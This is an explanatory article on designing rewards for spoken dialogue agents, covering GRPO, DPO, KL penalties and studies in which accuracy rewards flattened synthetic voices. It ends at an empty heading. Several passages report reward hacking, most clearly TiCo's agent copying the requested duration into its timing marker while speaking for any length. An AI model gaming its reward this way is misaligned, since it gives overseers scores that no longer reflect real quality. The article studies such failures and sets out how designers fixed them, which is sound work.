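# Designing rewards for spoken dialogue agents: emotion, speaking style and what the agent learns

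## How spoken dialogue agents work and how a reward trains them

A spoken dialogue agent is a computer program that takes speech as input and answers in speech. Voice assistants and the voice modes of chatbots are familiar examples. According to Gizchina's *ChatGPT’s ‘smartest voice model ever’ is rolling out to everyone* (2026), about 150 million people a week were using ChatGPT's voice mode when OpenAI moved it to a new family of models, GPT-Live, in July 2026.

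Developers first train a spoken dialogue agent on large amounts of text and recorded speech, then on examples of good answers. Increasingly, they add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the agent produces answers, a judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is the reward, and the judge can be any automatic scorer, such as a formula, a speech recogniser or another model. A judge can score a spoken answer on its content (the wording) and its delivery (how the agent speaks it).

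### Why the right answer can depend on the voice

*ParaS2S* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) tests spoken dialogue agents with the sentence "The city is planning to build a new mall near my house," said once in a happy voice and once in an angry one. The agent should talk cheerfully with the happy speaker about new shops and restaurants, but offer the angry speaker some sympathy and ask what the worry is. The words are the same both times, so an agent that works from a transcript has no basis for replying differently, and one of the two speakers will find it tone-deaf. Sarcasm makes the problem worse. If a user says the agent has "outdone" itself, the agent should thank them if they are sincere and offer something closer to an apology if they are not.

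Plenty of questions are not like this, of course. The name of the president is the same in any tone of voice.

Paralinguistic qualities are whatever a voice conveys beyond the words, including emotion, tone, pace, pitch, loudness, hesitation, and cues to the speaker's age or gender. Prosody is a narrower term for the melody, rhythm and stress of speech. Both matter in the speech the agent produces as well as the speech it hears, since the right sympathetic sentence would probably annoy the angry neighbour even more if the agent said it in a bright sales voice.

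### How developers build the agents

The oldest design is a chain of three programs. A speech recogniser transcribes the user's speech, a text model composes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud. This keeps the text model's reasoning intact. But *Which Speech Representation Better Matches Text-Native Reasoning?* (Ye, Tan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the chain is slow, passes errors from one part to the next, and loses emotion and prosody during transcription. OpenAI's voice mode began as such a chain. *OpenAI更新语音模型，C端交互体验向谷歌、豆包看齐* (吕, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, recalls that the early voice mode lost the intonation and background noise in its input and could not laugh or sing in its replies. In May 2024 OpenAI replaced the chain with a single model, GPT-4o.

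Single models of this sort process text and speech as tokens. A text token is a word or part of one, and a speech token is a code for a short slice of sound, typically 20 to 80 milliseconds long. Some speech tokens, called "phonetic", carry mainly the sounds of the words, and a separate program adds the speaker's identity and style afterwards. Others, called "acoustic", carry the voice itself. The difference matters for reward design because an agent that emits only phonetic tokens leaves part of its delivery to a program that training may never change.

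Nearly all of these agents still write text on the way to speech. *TiCo* (2026), which introduces an agent able to control how long it talks, includes a survey of 25 models released between March 2022 and February 2026, and 23 of them do so. They differ in how they arrange the text and the speech:

- An interleaved model produces one sequence in which stretches of text tokens and speech tokens alternate.
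- A parallel model produces both streams at once, usually from the same internal state through two separate output modules. Because speech runs through more tokens than text does, the text stream needs filler. Moshi, a well-known parallel model, inserts padding tokens so that each word appears at the moment the agent speaks it, as *RoboEgo System Card* (2025) explains.
- A thinker-talker model splits the work. The "thinker" writes the text, and the "talker" turns that text, together with the context of the conversation, into speech tokens.

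Alibaba's Qwen team uses the thinker-talker design. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a model whose two parts can take separate instructions, so a developer can set the wording and the voice independently. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) also describes training each part separately, using reinforcement learning to improve the thinker at tasks such as staying in character over a long conversation, and human preferences to train the talker. Interleaved and parallel models can't be separated as cleanly, because much the same parameters produce the words and the voice. An update meant to improve the wording can therefore also change the voice.

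Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) observe in *WavAlign* that open-source single models still do not consistently beat a strong chain, even though in theory they can be more expressive.

A related family of models takes in audio and writes only text. *A Survey of Audio Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual construction: an encoder turns the sound into numerical features, a connecting module maps these into the input format of a text model, and the text model writes the answer, often after some explicit reasoning. Because these models don't produce speech, reinforcement learning can't degrade their voice, so its successes with them carry over only partly to speaking agents. A listening model (a language model that accepts audio) can also serve as the judge by rating recordings.

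Any of the speaking designs may be turn-based, waiting for the user to finish, or full-duplex, able to listen and speak at the same time. A full-duplex agent can handle an interruption or say "uh-huh" while the user talks. *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (2025), a survey of audio models, found that most speech models were still turn-based. GPT-Live is full-duplex, and OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (September 2026) adds that it can pass harder reasoning to other models while it keeps talking. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) counts more than a dozen systems that claim to be full-duplex and finds that their abilities differ substantially. In all of them, silence and timing become part of the agent's behaviour, so a reward can train them well or badly.

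### One score for hundreds of tokens

Ye and colleagues found an average of 3.32 text tokens per second in about 256,000 recordings of people reading English aloud. Common speech tokenisers produce between 12.5 and 50 tokens per second, roughly 4 to 15 times as many. The count can be even higher with acoustic tokens, because many models use several codes for each slice of sound.

This would hardly matter if every token got its own grade. Usually the judge gives one score to the whole answer. A score of 2 out of 5 could reflect a wrong fact, a mispronounced name or a bored tone in the last sentence, and the score alone does not tell the training procedure which. It blames all 500-odd tokens alike. Researchers call this the problem of credit assignment, and it is harder in speech than in text for the plain reason that there are more tokens to share the credit and each one has less to do with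 the score. (The number of tokens does not settle which of them move the agent most. Chen and colleagues found that text tokens supplied most of the force of an update, while the speech tokens got a weak and noisy push.)

### Training by imitation

Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, trains the agent to imitate example answers token by token. It minimises

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

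where $x$ is the prompt (the user's speech and the conversation so far), $y^*$ is the example answer, and $\pi_\theta$ is the agent, so that the expression inside the logarithm is the probability the agent gives to the next token of the example. Every token brings its own correction. That makes SFT stable, and credit assignment hardly arises.

Training an agent by imitation to respond to tone of voice requires someone to record emotional prompts, label them, and record replies with fitting words and delivery. Yang and colleagues identify the cost of collecting these examples as a central bottleneck. Imitation also doesn't measure how good a reply is. It gives every token equal weight, so a token that encodes a stray click in the recording counts as much as one that carries the warmth the designer wanted.

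### Training by comparison: GRPO

Reinforcement learning trains an agent using scores for its responses instead of example responses to imitate. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), long the standard method, trains a second model alongside the agent to predict these scores. It then makes tokens more likely when they lead to a higher score than predicted, keeping each change to the agent small. The second model is usually about as large as the agent, so it adds substantially to the memory and computation needed for training.

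GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) does without it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced the method, and developers of spoken agents have since taken it up. For each prompt the agent produces a group of answers, the judge scores them, and each answer gets an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, and $\bar{r}$ and $s_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of all $G$ answers in the group. Suppose the agent gives the angry neighbour four replies and the judge scores them 5, 4, 4 and 1. The mean is 3.5, so the deviations are 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −2.5. Their squares average 2.25, which gives a standard deviation of 1.5. Dividing each deviation by 1.5 gives advantages of +1, +0.33, +0.33 and −1.67. Training makes every token of the best reply, text or speech, somewhat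 more likely, and it pushes down the tokens of the worst reply more strongly because that reply's advantage is larger in magnitude.

The full objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is

$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

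The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the agent produced the answer, and $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. Clipping limits each step. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, once a token from a good answer has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further in that round doesn't increase the objective. The last term is the KL penalty, explained below.

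GRPO uses only the differences between answers to the same prompt. Subtracting two points from every score in the example gives 3, 2, 2 and −1 and leaves the advantages unchanged. A harsh judge and a lenient one therefore train the agent identically if the gaps between their scores are the same. The judge needs within-prompt agreement, which means ranking several answers to one prompt in the order people would. A judge can look accurate across a large set of mixed prompts just by telling easy prompts from hard ones, but GRPO doesn't use that distinction.

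Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify tiny differences between scores. Scores of 4.01, 4.00, 4.00 and 3.97 also produce advantages of +1, +0.33, +0.33 and −1.67. If those differences are noise in the judge, the agent learns from them as strongly as it would from real differences in quality. If all four scores are equal, the agent learns nothing from the group.

### The KL penalty

An agent that chases a score without restraint can drift a long way from the speech it started with. The usual restraint is to reward the score and charge for the distance:

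$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big(r(x,y)\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually a frozen copy of the agent from before this stage of training. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the probabilities two models assign to possible answers differ, and is zero when they are the same. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for penalizing this divergence. The penalty keeps the agent producing the kinds of answer that the judge scores accurately, and it prevents the agent from collapsing into a single high-scoring answer.

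The objective has an exact solution, which shows what the coefficient $\beta$ does:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

With $\beta = 1$, an answer that scores one point more than another gains on it by a factor of about 2.7. With $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is about 22,000. So the same judge with the same errors can nudge an agent or remake it, depending on a setting that readers of a results table seldom look at. (The values are not comparable between projects that score on different scales; *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, Chen and colleagues 0.01.)

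The solution also multiplies by $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so an answer the starting agent would never give keeps a probability of zero however well it would score. GRPO reaches this limit sooner, because the judge can score only what the agent actually produces. An agent that never sounds sorry can't be rewarded for it. Yang and colleagues found that existing agents responded to contrasting tones of voice in much the same way, and gave their own agent a warm-up round of SFT before reinforcement learning.

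### Training on pairs: DPO

Rewards are often based on comparisons in which people, or a judge, pick the better of two answers. One way to use these comparisons is to train a reward model, which is a judge that learns from ratings or preferences. Training usually assumes that answer 1 beats answer 2 with probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are their scores and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. An answer that scores one point higher than the other therefore has a 73% chance of being preferred. The reward model then supplies the scores for PPO or GRPO.

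DPO (direct preference optimisation) skips the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the exact solution above around, so that it expresses the reward in terms of the agent, and put the result into the preference formula. What remains is a loss on pairs:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

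with $y^+$ the preferred answer and $y^-$ the rejected one. Before training, the agent and its reference are the same, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that with $\beta = 0.1$ the preferred answer becomes ten times more likely than it was and the rejected one ten times less likely. The loss drops to 0.49, and the pull from this pair weakens, since the agent now leans the right way. The reference model sits inside the formula, so DPO needs no separate KL term.

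Like GRPO, DPO is unaffected by the absolute level of the reward, because any amount that depends only on the prompt cancels out when answers are compared. GRPO samples new answers throughout training, while DPO in its basic form uses a fixed collection. Using fixed answers takes less computation, but it means DPO can't correct for new faults the agent develops during training.

In DPO, the choice of preference pairs serves as the reward. To train for sound quality, Arora, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, built pairs in which both answers have identical text, so the preference can depend only on the voice. They also adapted DPO to full-duplex agents that speak in short blocks, by adding up the blocks' log-probabilities and applying the preference to the whole utterance.

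### Hacked rewards and blind ones

Reward hacking means raising the score without achieving what the designer wanted it to measure. *TiCo* trains an agent to speak for a requested time, such as 15 seconds. While planning an answer, the agent writes markers into its text that estimate the seconds elapsed. The main reward compares the last marker with the requested time but doesn't measure the audio's length, so the agent can get full marks by copying "15 seconds" from the instruction into the final marker and then speaking for any length of time. *TiCo* reports that GRPO alone frequently led to reward hacking, so it adds penalties for copying the requested time and for repeating markers, and continues some SFT alongside GRPO. Reward hacking may also affect how speech sounds, and Chen and colleagues warn of answers that score well but sound unnatural.

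A reward that doesn't measure a quality fails differently, without the agent exploiting a loophole. Suppose the judge reads only transcripts, and the agent gives the angry neighbour the same sympathetic sentence four times, once warmly and three times in a flat voice. All four replies get the same score, so every advantage is zero and training does not reinforce warmth. More often the wording differs too, and the best-worded reply's advantage of +1 applies to all its tokens, including the speech tokens that carry its tone of voice. Over many prompts these accidental effects may cancel out, but they might not if livelier wording tends to come with a sharper voice.

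Reward hacking and blind rewards need different fixes. When an agent hacks a reward, the score stops matching people's opinion of the quality it is supposed to measure, and the designer has to repair the measurement. A blind reward can score the content accurately, and the score can keep rising because the content is improving, while the delivery gets worse. A stricter judge of wording will not help, and the designer will find the problem only by listening to the answers or adding a measure of the voice.

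## What an agent learns when the reward ignores the voice

A designer who already has a reward should first find out what it fails to measure. The clearest evidence of how such a gap can affect training comes from speech synthesisers, because the words they speak stay the same. If listeners like a synthesiser less after training even though it makes fewer mistakes, its delivery must have changed.

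### Fewer errors and a flatter voice

Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, built a speech synthesiser for Korean call centres. They started with Llasa-1B, an open model that generates acoustic speech tokens, trained it on about 36,000 hours of Korean speech, and adapted it to one woman's conversational style with 18 hours of recorded customer calls. To test it, they synthesised 50 lines from real calls and had a speech recogniser transcribe the audio, and 2.90% of the characters in the transcripts were wrong. This character error rate (CER) is a standard automatic measure of how intelligible synthetic speech is.

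The team then applied GRPO with a reward based on speech recognition. The reward combines the CER, $c$, with a negative log-likelihood, $\ell$, which is high when the recogniser finds the correct text improbable given the audio:

$$U_c = 1-\tanh(\tau_c\, c), \qquad U_\ell = e^{-\ell/\tau_\ell}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{0.6/U_c + 0.4/U_\ell}$$

The constants $\tau_c$ and $\tau_\ell$ set how quickly each part falls as its measurement worsens. Both parts lie between 0 and 1, and $R$ is their weighted harmonic mean. This mean stays low if either part is low, so high confidence can't make up for many wrong characters.

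The formula doesn't include pitch, and it may even favour a flat voice. Suppose the synthesiser reads a sentence four times and the recogniser transcribes every reading perfectly, but one reading is monotone and slightly easier to recognise. With both constants set to 3, and $\ell$ at 0.30 for the lively readings and 0.15 for the monotone one, the lively readings each get a reward of 0.96 and the monotone one gets 0.98. GRPO turns that small gap into an advantage of +1.73 for the monotone reading and −0.58 for each lively one. Shin and colleagues did not test whether this happened. But Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text-to-Speech with Large Language Models*, used almost the same reward and found that the CER part was already at its maximum for most samples, so only the recogniser's confidence distinguished them.

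Shin and colleagues trained on 1.6 million text prompts. The character error rate (CER) fell to 2.20%, the lowest of the 12 systems they compared. The synthesiser's pitch also varied less, though they show this only in a plot of pitch values and don't quantify the change. They also asked 27 people to compare pairs of anonymous recordings and choose the one with more natural pitch and flow. They used the 596 votes to calculate Elo ratings, the kind used to rank chess players.

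| Version of the synthesiser | Character error rate | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.90% | 1150 |
| GRPO on transcription accuracy | 2.20% | 754 |
| GRPO on transcription accuracy and speaker similarity | 42.63% | 879 |
| DPO, round 1 | 5.80% | 1097 |
| DPO, round 2 | 3.60% | 1190 |
| DPO, round 3 | 3.30% | 1064 |

On the usual Elo scale, a 396-point gap means listeners would prefer the original voice to the GRPO voice about nine times in ten. The GRPO voice ranked last of the nine rated systems, behind three commercial services that all made more errors than it did.

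### Utterances that fail to end

Shin and colleagues added a third part to the reward, voice similarity, to counter the monotony. A speaker recogniser converts each recording into a list of numbers that characterises the voice, and the cosine similarity $s$ between two lists measures how alike the voices are. The team rescaled $s$ to $U_s = (s+1)/2$ and weighted the three parts 0.5 for character errors, 0.3 for likelihood and 0.2 for similarity.

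Similarity rose, but the character error rate (CER) reached 42.63%. The synthesiser often kept speaking after it had finished the text because it failed to produce the end-of-utterance token. The team regards this as partial reward hacking but doesn't explain why the penalty for character errors failed to prevent it. Listeners still rated this version above the one with a CER of 2.20%, so they must have strongly disliked that version's monotone voice.

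Speaker similarity was an odd choice for restoring expression. A good speaker recogniser should identify the same woman whether she sounds bored or delighted, so its similarity score should reflect little of the expression that the first round of GRPO had removed.

However, it can be harmless in a different design. In *EmphTTS*, Li, Silas and colleagues (2026) trained a synthesiser to stress chosen words, as in "Your appointment is on *Tuesday*". Their reward combined word errors, speaker similarity and a score for stressing the right words. GRPO trained only a small module that picks the utterance's length, up to 30 seconds, so an endless utterance was impossible. A frozen synthesiser then produced the sound. A separate detector's F1 score for emphasis, which penalises both missed and misplaced stress, rose from 0.67 to 0.75, and word errors fell from 4.52% to 3.25%. The team didn't try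 the reward without its emphasis score, so that score's contribution is unknown.

*Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) describes safeguards for a synthesiser that does have to generate its own stop token. Its reward penalises unusual lengths, and samples with no stop token don't enter the GRPO update. The reward also has a variety term, meant to prevent mechanical speech, and a prosody term. The prosody term covers pauses and steady progress through the text, so a monotone reading with well-placed pauses might still score well on it.

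### What human preferences recovered

Shin and colleagues had more success with DPO. In each of three rounds, the current synthesiser produced new samples, people marked which sample they preferred in each of 200 pairs, and the team trained the synthesiser on those pairs. The DPO reference model was the synthesiser from the previous round, so training limited how much the synthesiser changed in each round, but not in total.

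DPO training started again from the synthesiser as it was before GRPO, so it did not repair the monotone voice, although the paper says it restored prosodic variation. The first round lowered the synthesiser's preference rating slightly, from 1150 to 1097, and doubled its errors. The second round raised the rating to 1190, and the third lowered it to 1064. The paper suggests that the pairs became less informative as the gaps between preferred and rejected samples narrowed.

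All three DPO versions beat the GRPO voice by more than 300 points, which is strong evidence that preference pairs avoid the flattening. The evidence that they improve on the original voice is much weaker. The 596 votes gave each of the nine systems about 130 comparisons, so each rating has a standard error of roughly 30 points, and the second round's 40-point lead could easily be due to chance.

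### When a transcription reward does no harm

Liu and colleagues used the same formula and weights (0.6 and 0.4) and got a better result. They trained CosyVoice2, another open synthesiser, and had ten native speakers per language rate its naturalness from 1 to 5. The English rating rose from 4.22 to 4.43, and the Chinese, Japanese and Korean ratings also improved significantly. They also trained Llasa-1B, the model Shin and colleagues had started from. Its error rate in Chinese fell from 7.73% to 1.30%, and its naturalness ratings did not change significantly.

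So a transcription reward doesn't always flatten speech. One likely reason is that Liu and colleagues trained less. They used 4,000 sentences, while the Korean experiment used 400 times as many prompts, and they restrained the training with a KL coefficient of 0.1. Shin and colleagues don't report their coefficient. The kind of token may also matter. CosyVoice2 generates mainly phonetic tokens, so training had less of the voice to damage. Neither experiment tests these explanations separately.

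Ren, Li and colleagues later isolated the effect of the reward more cleanly in *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability* (2026). They trained a model to read lines from Chinese dramas in a voice that suits the character and the scene. They first used SFT, then ran GRPO several times from the resulting model, changing only the reward. Trained annotators rated how well the delivery suited the role on a scale from 0.5 to 5.

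Using CER as the only reward cut errors from 3.33% to 0.78% but lowered the rating for delivery from 3.18 to 2.33. The paper describes the resulting speech as flatter and less expressive. Its KL coefficient was 0.001, a hundredth of the one Liu and colleagues used, which is consistent with the idea that a weak KL penalty lets delivery drift further.

Ren and colleagues also built a reward for style, in which a speech model calculates how probable the actor's original recording would be as a continuation of the synthesiser's reading of a line. When this was the only reward, the synthesiser learned to add repetitive sounds at the end of its lines, with 61% of characters wrong and a rating of 1.15. Using both rewards gave 1.13% errors and a rating of 3.58, which was higher than before reinforcement learning, so GRPO itself did not flatten the voice.

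*HPRO* (2026) reports a similar result for emotional speech synthesis. Removing every emotion reward produced the lowest word error rate in its comparison, 3.80%, but the speech had little emotion. Removing the content rewards instead raised the word error rate to 13.61%. *Fish Audio Drama 3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a synthesiser for expressive speech trained without transcription, sound-quality or speaker-similarity rewards. According to the report, each of these either penalises expressiveness or can't detect it, so a single model of human preference supplies the whole reward.

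### A correctness reward and shrinking reasoning

Text can lose unmeasured qualities in much the same way. *Step-Audio-R1 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company StepFun, describes a listening model that writes out its reasoning before its answer. For audio questions the reward is

$$R = 0.8 \times \mathbb{1}(\text{answer correct}) + 0.2 \times \mathbb{1}(\text{reasoning present})$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A correct answer with reasoning scores 1.0, a correct answer without it scores 0.8, and a wrong answer with reasoning scores 0.2. The format part is therefore too small to make a reasoned mistake worth more than a correct guess.

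StepFun trained the model without the format part of the reward, and its reasoning fell from about 3,000 tokens per answer to fewer than 1,500 by the 60th training iteration. With the format part, reasoning stayed between 2,300 and 2,800 tokens in the later iterations. Accuracy on MMAU, a benchmark of questions about speech, music and other sounds, was 76.5% without the format part and 77.7% with it.

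StepFun's explanation is that reinforcement learning drifts towards the strategy that uses the fewest tokens. Yet neither version of the reward charges anything for length. A more cautious reading is that a reward for correct answers gives the model no reason to keep reasoning that it can do without, and StepFun had set the KL coefficient to zero, so nothing else held the reasoning in place. (StepFun also writes that the format part made training converge faster, but its own figures point the other way: about 35 to 40 iterations to reach a reward of 0.70 with it, and about 25 without.)

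The format part checks only that some reasoning is present, so a single sentence gets the same 0.2 as 3,000 tokens, and reasoning about a transcript gets as much as reasoning about the sound. StepFun knew of the second problem from earlier audio models, which would cite a song's lyrics instead of its minor key to explain why it was sad. It dealt with this outside the reward by filtering the data before each round of SFT, keeping only examples whose reasoning mentioned features of the sound.

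The loss of reasoning is a firmer result than its effect on accuracy. The difference in accuracy is 1.2 points and StepFun reports no repeated runs, so it is hard to say how much the extra reasoning improves accuracy. Guo and colleagues list 15 methods for training audio models to reason. All of them reward accuracy, and 11 also reward format. They also cite R1-AQA, in which written reasoning brought no improvement under GRPO, and Omni-R1, which found that many MMAU questions can be answered from the text alone. A higher MMAU score may therefore owe little to better listening.

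### The "verifiable reward trap"

StepFun's next report, *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report* (2026), turns from reasoning to conversation. It argues that correctness rewards lead audio models into a "verifiable reward trap". These rewards measure whether the model gives the one correct label, such as a number or a category, but don't measure natural prosody, emotional continuity or coherence. StepFun writes that after long training of this kind, models become more accurate, but their answers become terse, mechanical and emotionally flat.

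By definition, a reward that only compares an answer with a reference can't measure warmth. Whether warmth then declines is an empirical question. StepFun calls the decline "consistent and reproducible", but its report contains no measurements of it, such as answer length or people's ratings at successive stages of training.

The remedy is a reward model that compares the agent's answer with a reference answer, given the conversation so far and sometimes a rubric (a list of criteria for that task). If a user asked three turns ago for brief replies, the rubric can specify that the latest reply should still be brief. For qualities that are harder to write down, such as a natural tone, the reward model has no rubric and judges which answer is better overall. In both cases it rates the comparison on a scale with several levels, and StepFun converts this rating into a number and uses it as the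 reward in PPO, with a KL penalty.

StepFun trains on both kinds of example together. When it trained on them in separate stages, the agent tended to lose behaviour it had learned in the earlier stage.

Step-Audio-R1.5 scored 41.15 on Audio MultiChallenge, a benchmark of spoken conversations over several turns, compared with 24.61 for Step-Audio-R1. The average over eight benchmarks rose from 72.50 to 77.97, but the score on Spoken MQA, a set of spoken mathematics problems, fell from 95.06 to 93.74.

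About 80% of the rise in the average comes from two benchmarks, Audio MultiChallenge and StepFun's own Step-Dialogue-Understanding. In the second, speakers ask about their own voices, for example how old they sound. The score on that test rose from 64.37 to 82.76, a difference of 16 correct answers on a test with only 87 questions.

These are real improvements, but they are weak evidence about the trap. Step-Audio-R1.5 outputs only text, so it has no prosody of its own to lose or recover. Audio MultiChallenge tests whether a model remembers earlier details, follows instructions, stays consistent and handles users correcting themselves mid-sentence, all of which an agent could do coldly. StepFun reports no test in which people listened to the agent or rated how it felt to talk to it.

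Even the improvement in conversation may not come from the reward. StepFun also added a new training stage on audio and reasoning, followed by new SFT on conversations with several turns. The SFT taught the model to keep track of context, follow instructions and handle interruptions and revisions, which are roughly the skills Audio MultiChallenge measures. A fair test would give the new training to two copies of the model, then use the old reward on one and the new reward on the other. Reporting the score just before reinforcement learning would also have helped.

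StepFun's follow-up, StepAudio 2.5, includes a real-time version for spoken conversation and uses a similar reward model. According to *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* (2026), people who tried it in a mobile app rated it 10 points above the next-best system. This adds the missing human evaluation, but the report again doesn't compare the agent with the same agent trained on a different reward.

### A controlled test in text

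Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, ran the comparison that StepFun left out, though with text models. They trained the same small model on 5,000 prompts with the same PPO settings, varying only the reward and where the prompts came from. The reward was either a check of the final answer or a score from a reward model trained on human preferences. They measured conversational quality with AlpacaEval 2, in which another language model compares pairs of answers, and adjusted the results for answer length.

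| Training prompts | Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | MATH500 (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 4.3 | 71.6 |
| Mathematics | Correctness | 29.9 | 79.8 |
| Mathematics | Preference model | 34.3 | 78.8 |
| Questions from many subjects | Correctness | 35.1 | 77.6 |
| Questions from many subjects | Preference model | 47.8 | 78.6 |
| Open-ended chat | Preference model | 61.2 | 79.2 |

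The correctness reward improved conversation considerably, which is not what one would expect of a trap, but the model still scored far below the best result. Replacing that reward with the preference model added only 4.4 points when the prompts were mathematics problems, but 12.7 when they came from many subjects. Two correct solutions to an equation give a preference model little to distinguish. A better reward therefore needs prompts that allow good answers to differ, and StepFun changed both its training data and its reward.

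The starting model in these runs could barely hold a conversation, so the runs could not show much decline. Yin and colleagues also took the model with the best chat score and trained it further on correctness, which is a closer test of StepFun's claim. With mathematics prompts, its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2, while its score on Arena-Hard, a second chat benchmark, barely changed. With questions from many subjects, it lost less than a point on either benchmark. Correctness training can therefore damage conversation, but in this experiment the damage depended on the prompts and the benchmark.

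None of this measures a voice, and the best evidence that an accuracy reward makes spoken delivery worse is still the work on synthesisers, above all the experiment by Ren and colleagues. Their reward measured transcription accuracy, however, while StepFun's claim is about answers to questions. A speaking agent trained only on correct answers would plausibly lose expression too, but the StepFun reports don't demonstrate it.

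### How to check a reward before training

A designer can find many of these gaps without training anything:

1. List the qualities the agent should have, including the ones it already has.
2. For each quality, take a good answer and make a second version that is worse in that respect and otherwise the same.
3. Score both versions and see whether the score falls.

The table shows how two common rewards would change, if at all, if one thing went wrong in a quick, warm and sympathetic reply to the neighbour who is angry about the new mall. The first reward compares a speech recogniser's transcript of the reply with the text the agent meant to speak. The second comes from a judge that reads the intended text.

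| Change to the reply | Transcription reward | Text judge |
|---|---|---|
| The agent mumbles "mall" | Falls | No change |
| It leaves out the sympathy | No change | Falls |
| It speaks in a flat voice | No change, or rises | No change |
| It waits three seconds before answering | No change | No change |

Adding the two rewards together would cover the mumbling and the missing sympathy. The flat voice and the delay would still cost nothing.

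The most urgent problem is a score that rises when the answer gets worse, because training will push the agent toward worse answers. If the score stays the same in such cases, training may still preserve quality, as it apparently did for Liu and colleagues, but the reward doesn't ensure this.

Audio software can flatten the pitch of a recording without changing the words or timing, but it may also add artefacts that cause an emotion recogniser to make mistakes. The designer should therefore pass the good recording in each pair through the same software with the pitch unchanged.

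If the judge is an audio language model, it may fail because it can't recognise the emotion or because it gives the emotion too little weight. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) separates these possibilities by asking judges to name the speaker's emotion and by giving them a transcript with the correct emotions marked. A judge that does well with the marked transcript but badly with the audio probably has trouble recognising the emotion.

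Qualities the agent already has are the easiest to leave off the list. Few people would think to list "stops talking at the end of the sentence", but the Korean synthesiser lost that ability. The check also won't reveal every way an agent might exploit a reward during training. The designer should measure any quality that doesn't affect the score before training and again at each checkpoint, especially if the KL penalty is weak or absent.

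## Deciding which emotion and speaking style count as good

A designer has to decide what a good reply sounds like before deliberately making a worse version of it. People agree that mumbling is bad, but reasonable people disagree about emotion and style. The reward will train the agent to follow whatever preference the designer builds into it, even if the designer did so by accident.

### Matching the user's emotion or steadying it

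When a user sounds happy, a happy reply shows that the agent has noticed. Matching the user's emotion is also easy to score, because a judge only has to compare two emotions. But an agent that matches anger will shout at angry customers. The alternative is to steady the user by staying calm, though a slow, soothing voice may suggest to someone with an urgent problem that nobody is hurrying to help.

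*EmoS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for judging the emotional quality of spoken replies, uses both approaches. In one example, a user exclaims with joy at winning a university place, and the best reply is excited and fast. In another, a furious customer has lost a set of bidding documents an hour before the deadline. The best reply is calm and comforting but slightly fast, so it matches the customer's hurry but not the anger. A neutral, slow reply gets a lower grade.

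That is probably a better default than matching everything or soothing everyone, although the paper doesn't compare the approaches with real users.

### Other choices about the target

Designers can reward an agent for sounding like recordings of skilled people, without having to define good delivery in writing. But each recording captures only one of many good deliveries, so a warm reply might score lower just for pausing in a different place. And if the recordings come from tired call-centre staff, the agent will learn to sound tired. A written description of what suits the situation allows for many good deliveries, but raters have to interpret it.

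The designer must also choose between one correct style and a graded scale. One correct style is simpler to score, but the agent learns little from GRPO once it usually gets the style right, because four matching replies receive equal scores. A graded scale can separate an adequate reply from an excellent one, but it creates more disagreement about where one grade ends and the next begins.

Scoring each turn separately ties each score to a short stretch of speech. But an agent could apologise well in five turns in a row and score highly on each, even if the repetition became unbearable. A score for the whole conversation would catch this, but training would have to spread that score over thousands of tokens. A workable compromise is to judge each reply in the context of the earlier turns. *EmoS* does this in the tasks where the user's mood changes during the dialogue, and grades only the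 last reply.

Finally, a company may want a fixed house style. It is easier to test, and the agent doesn't have to guess anything about the user. A style that varies with the user can serve more people well, but every wrong guess affects how the agent speaks. The designer can also fix the voice and general manner, let pace and warmth vary within limits, and let users change the settings by asking.

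### How EmoS grades a reply

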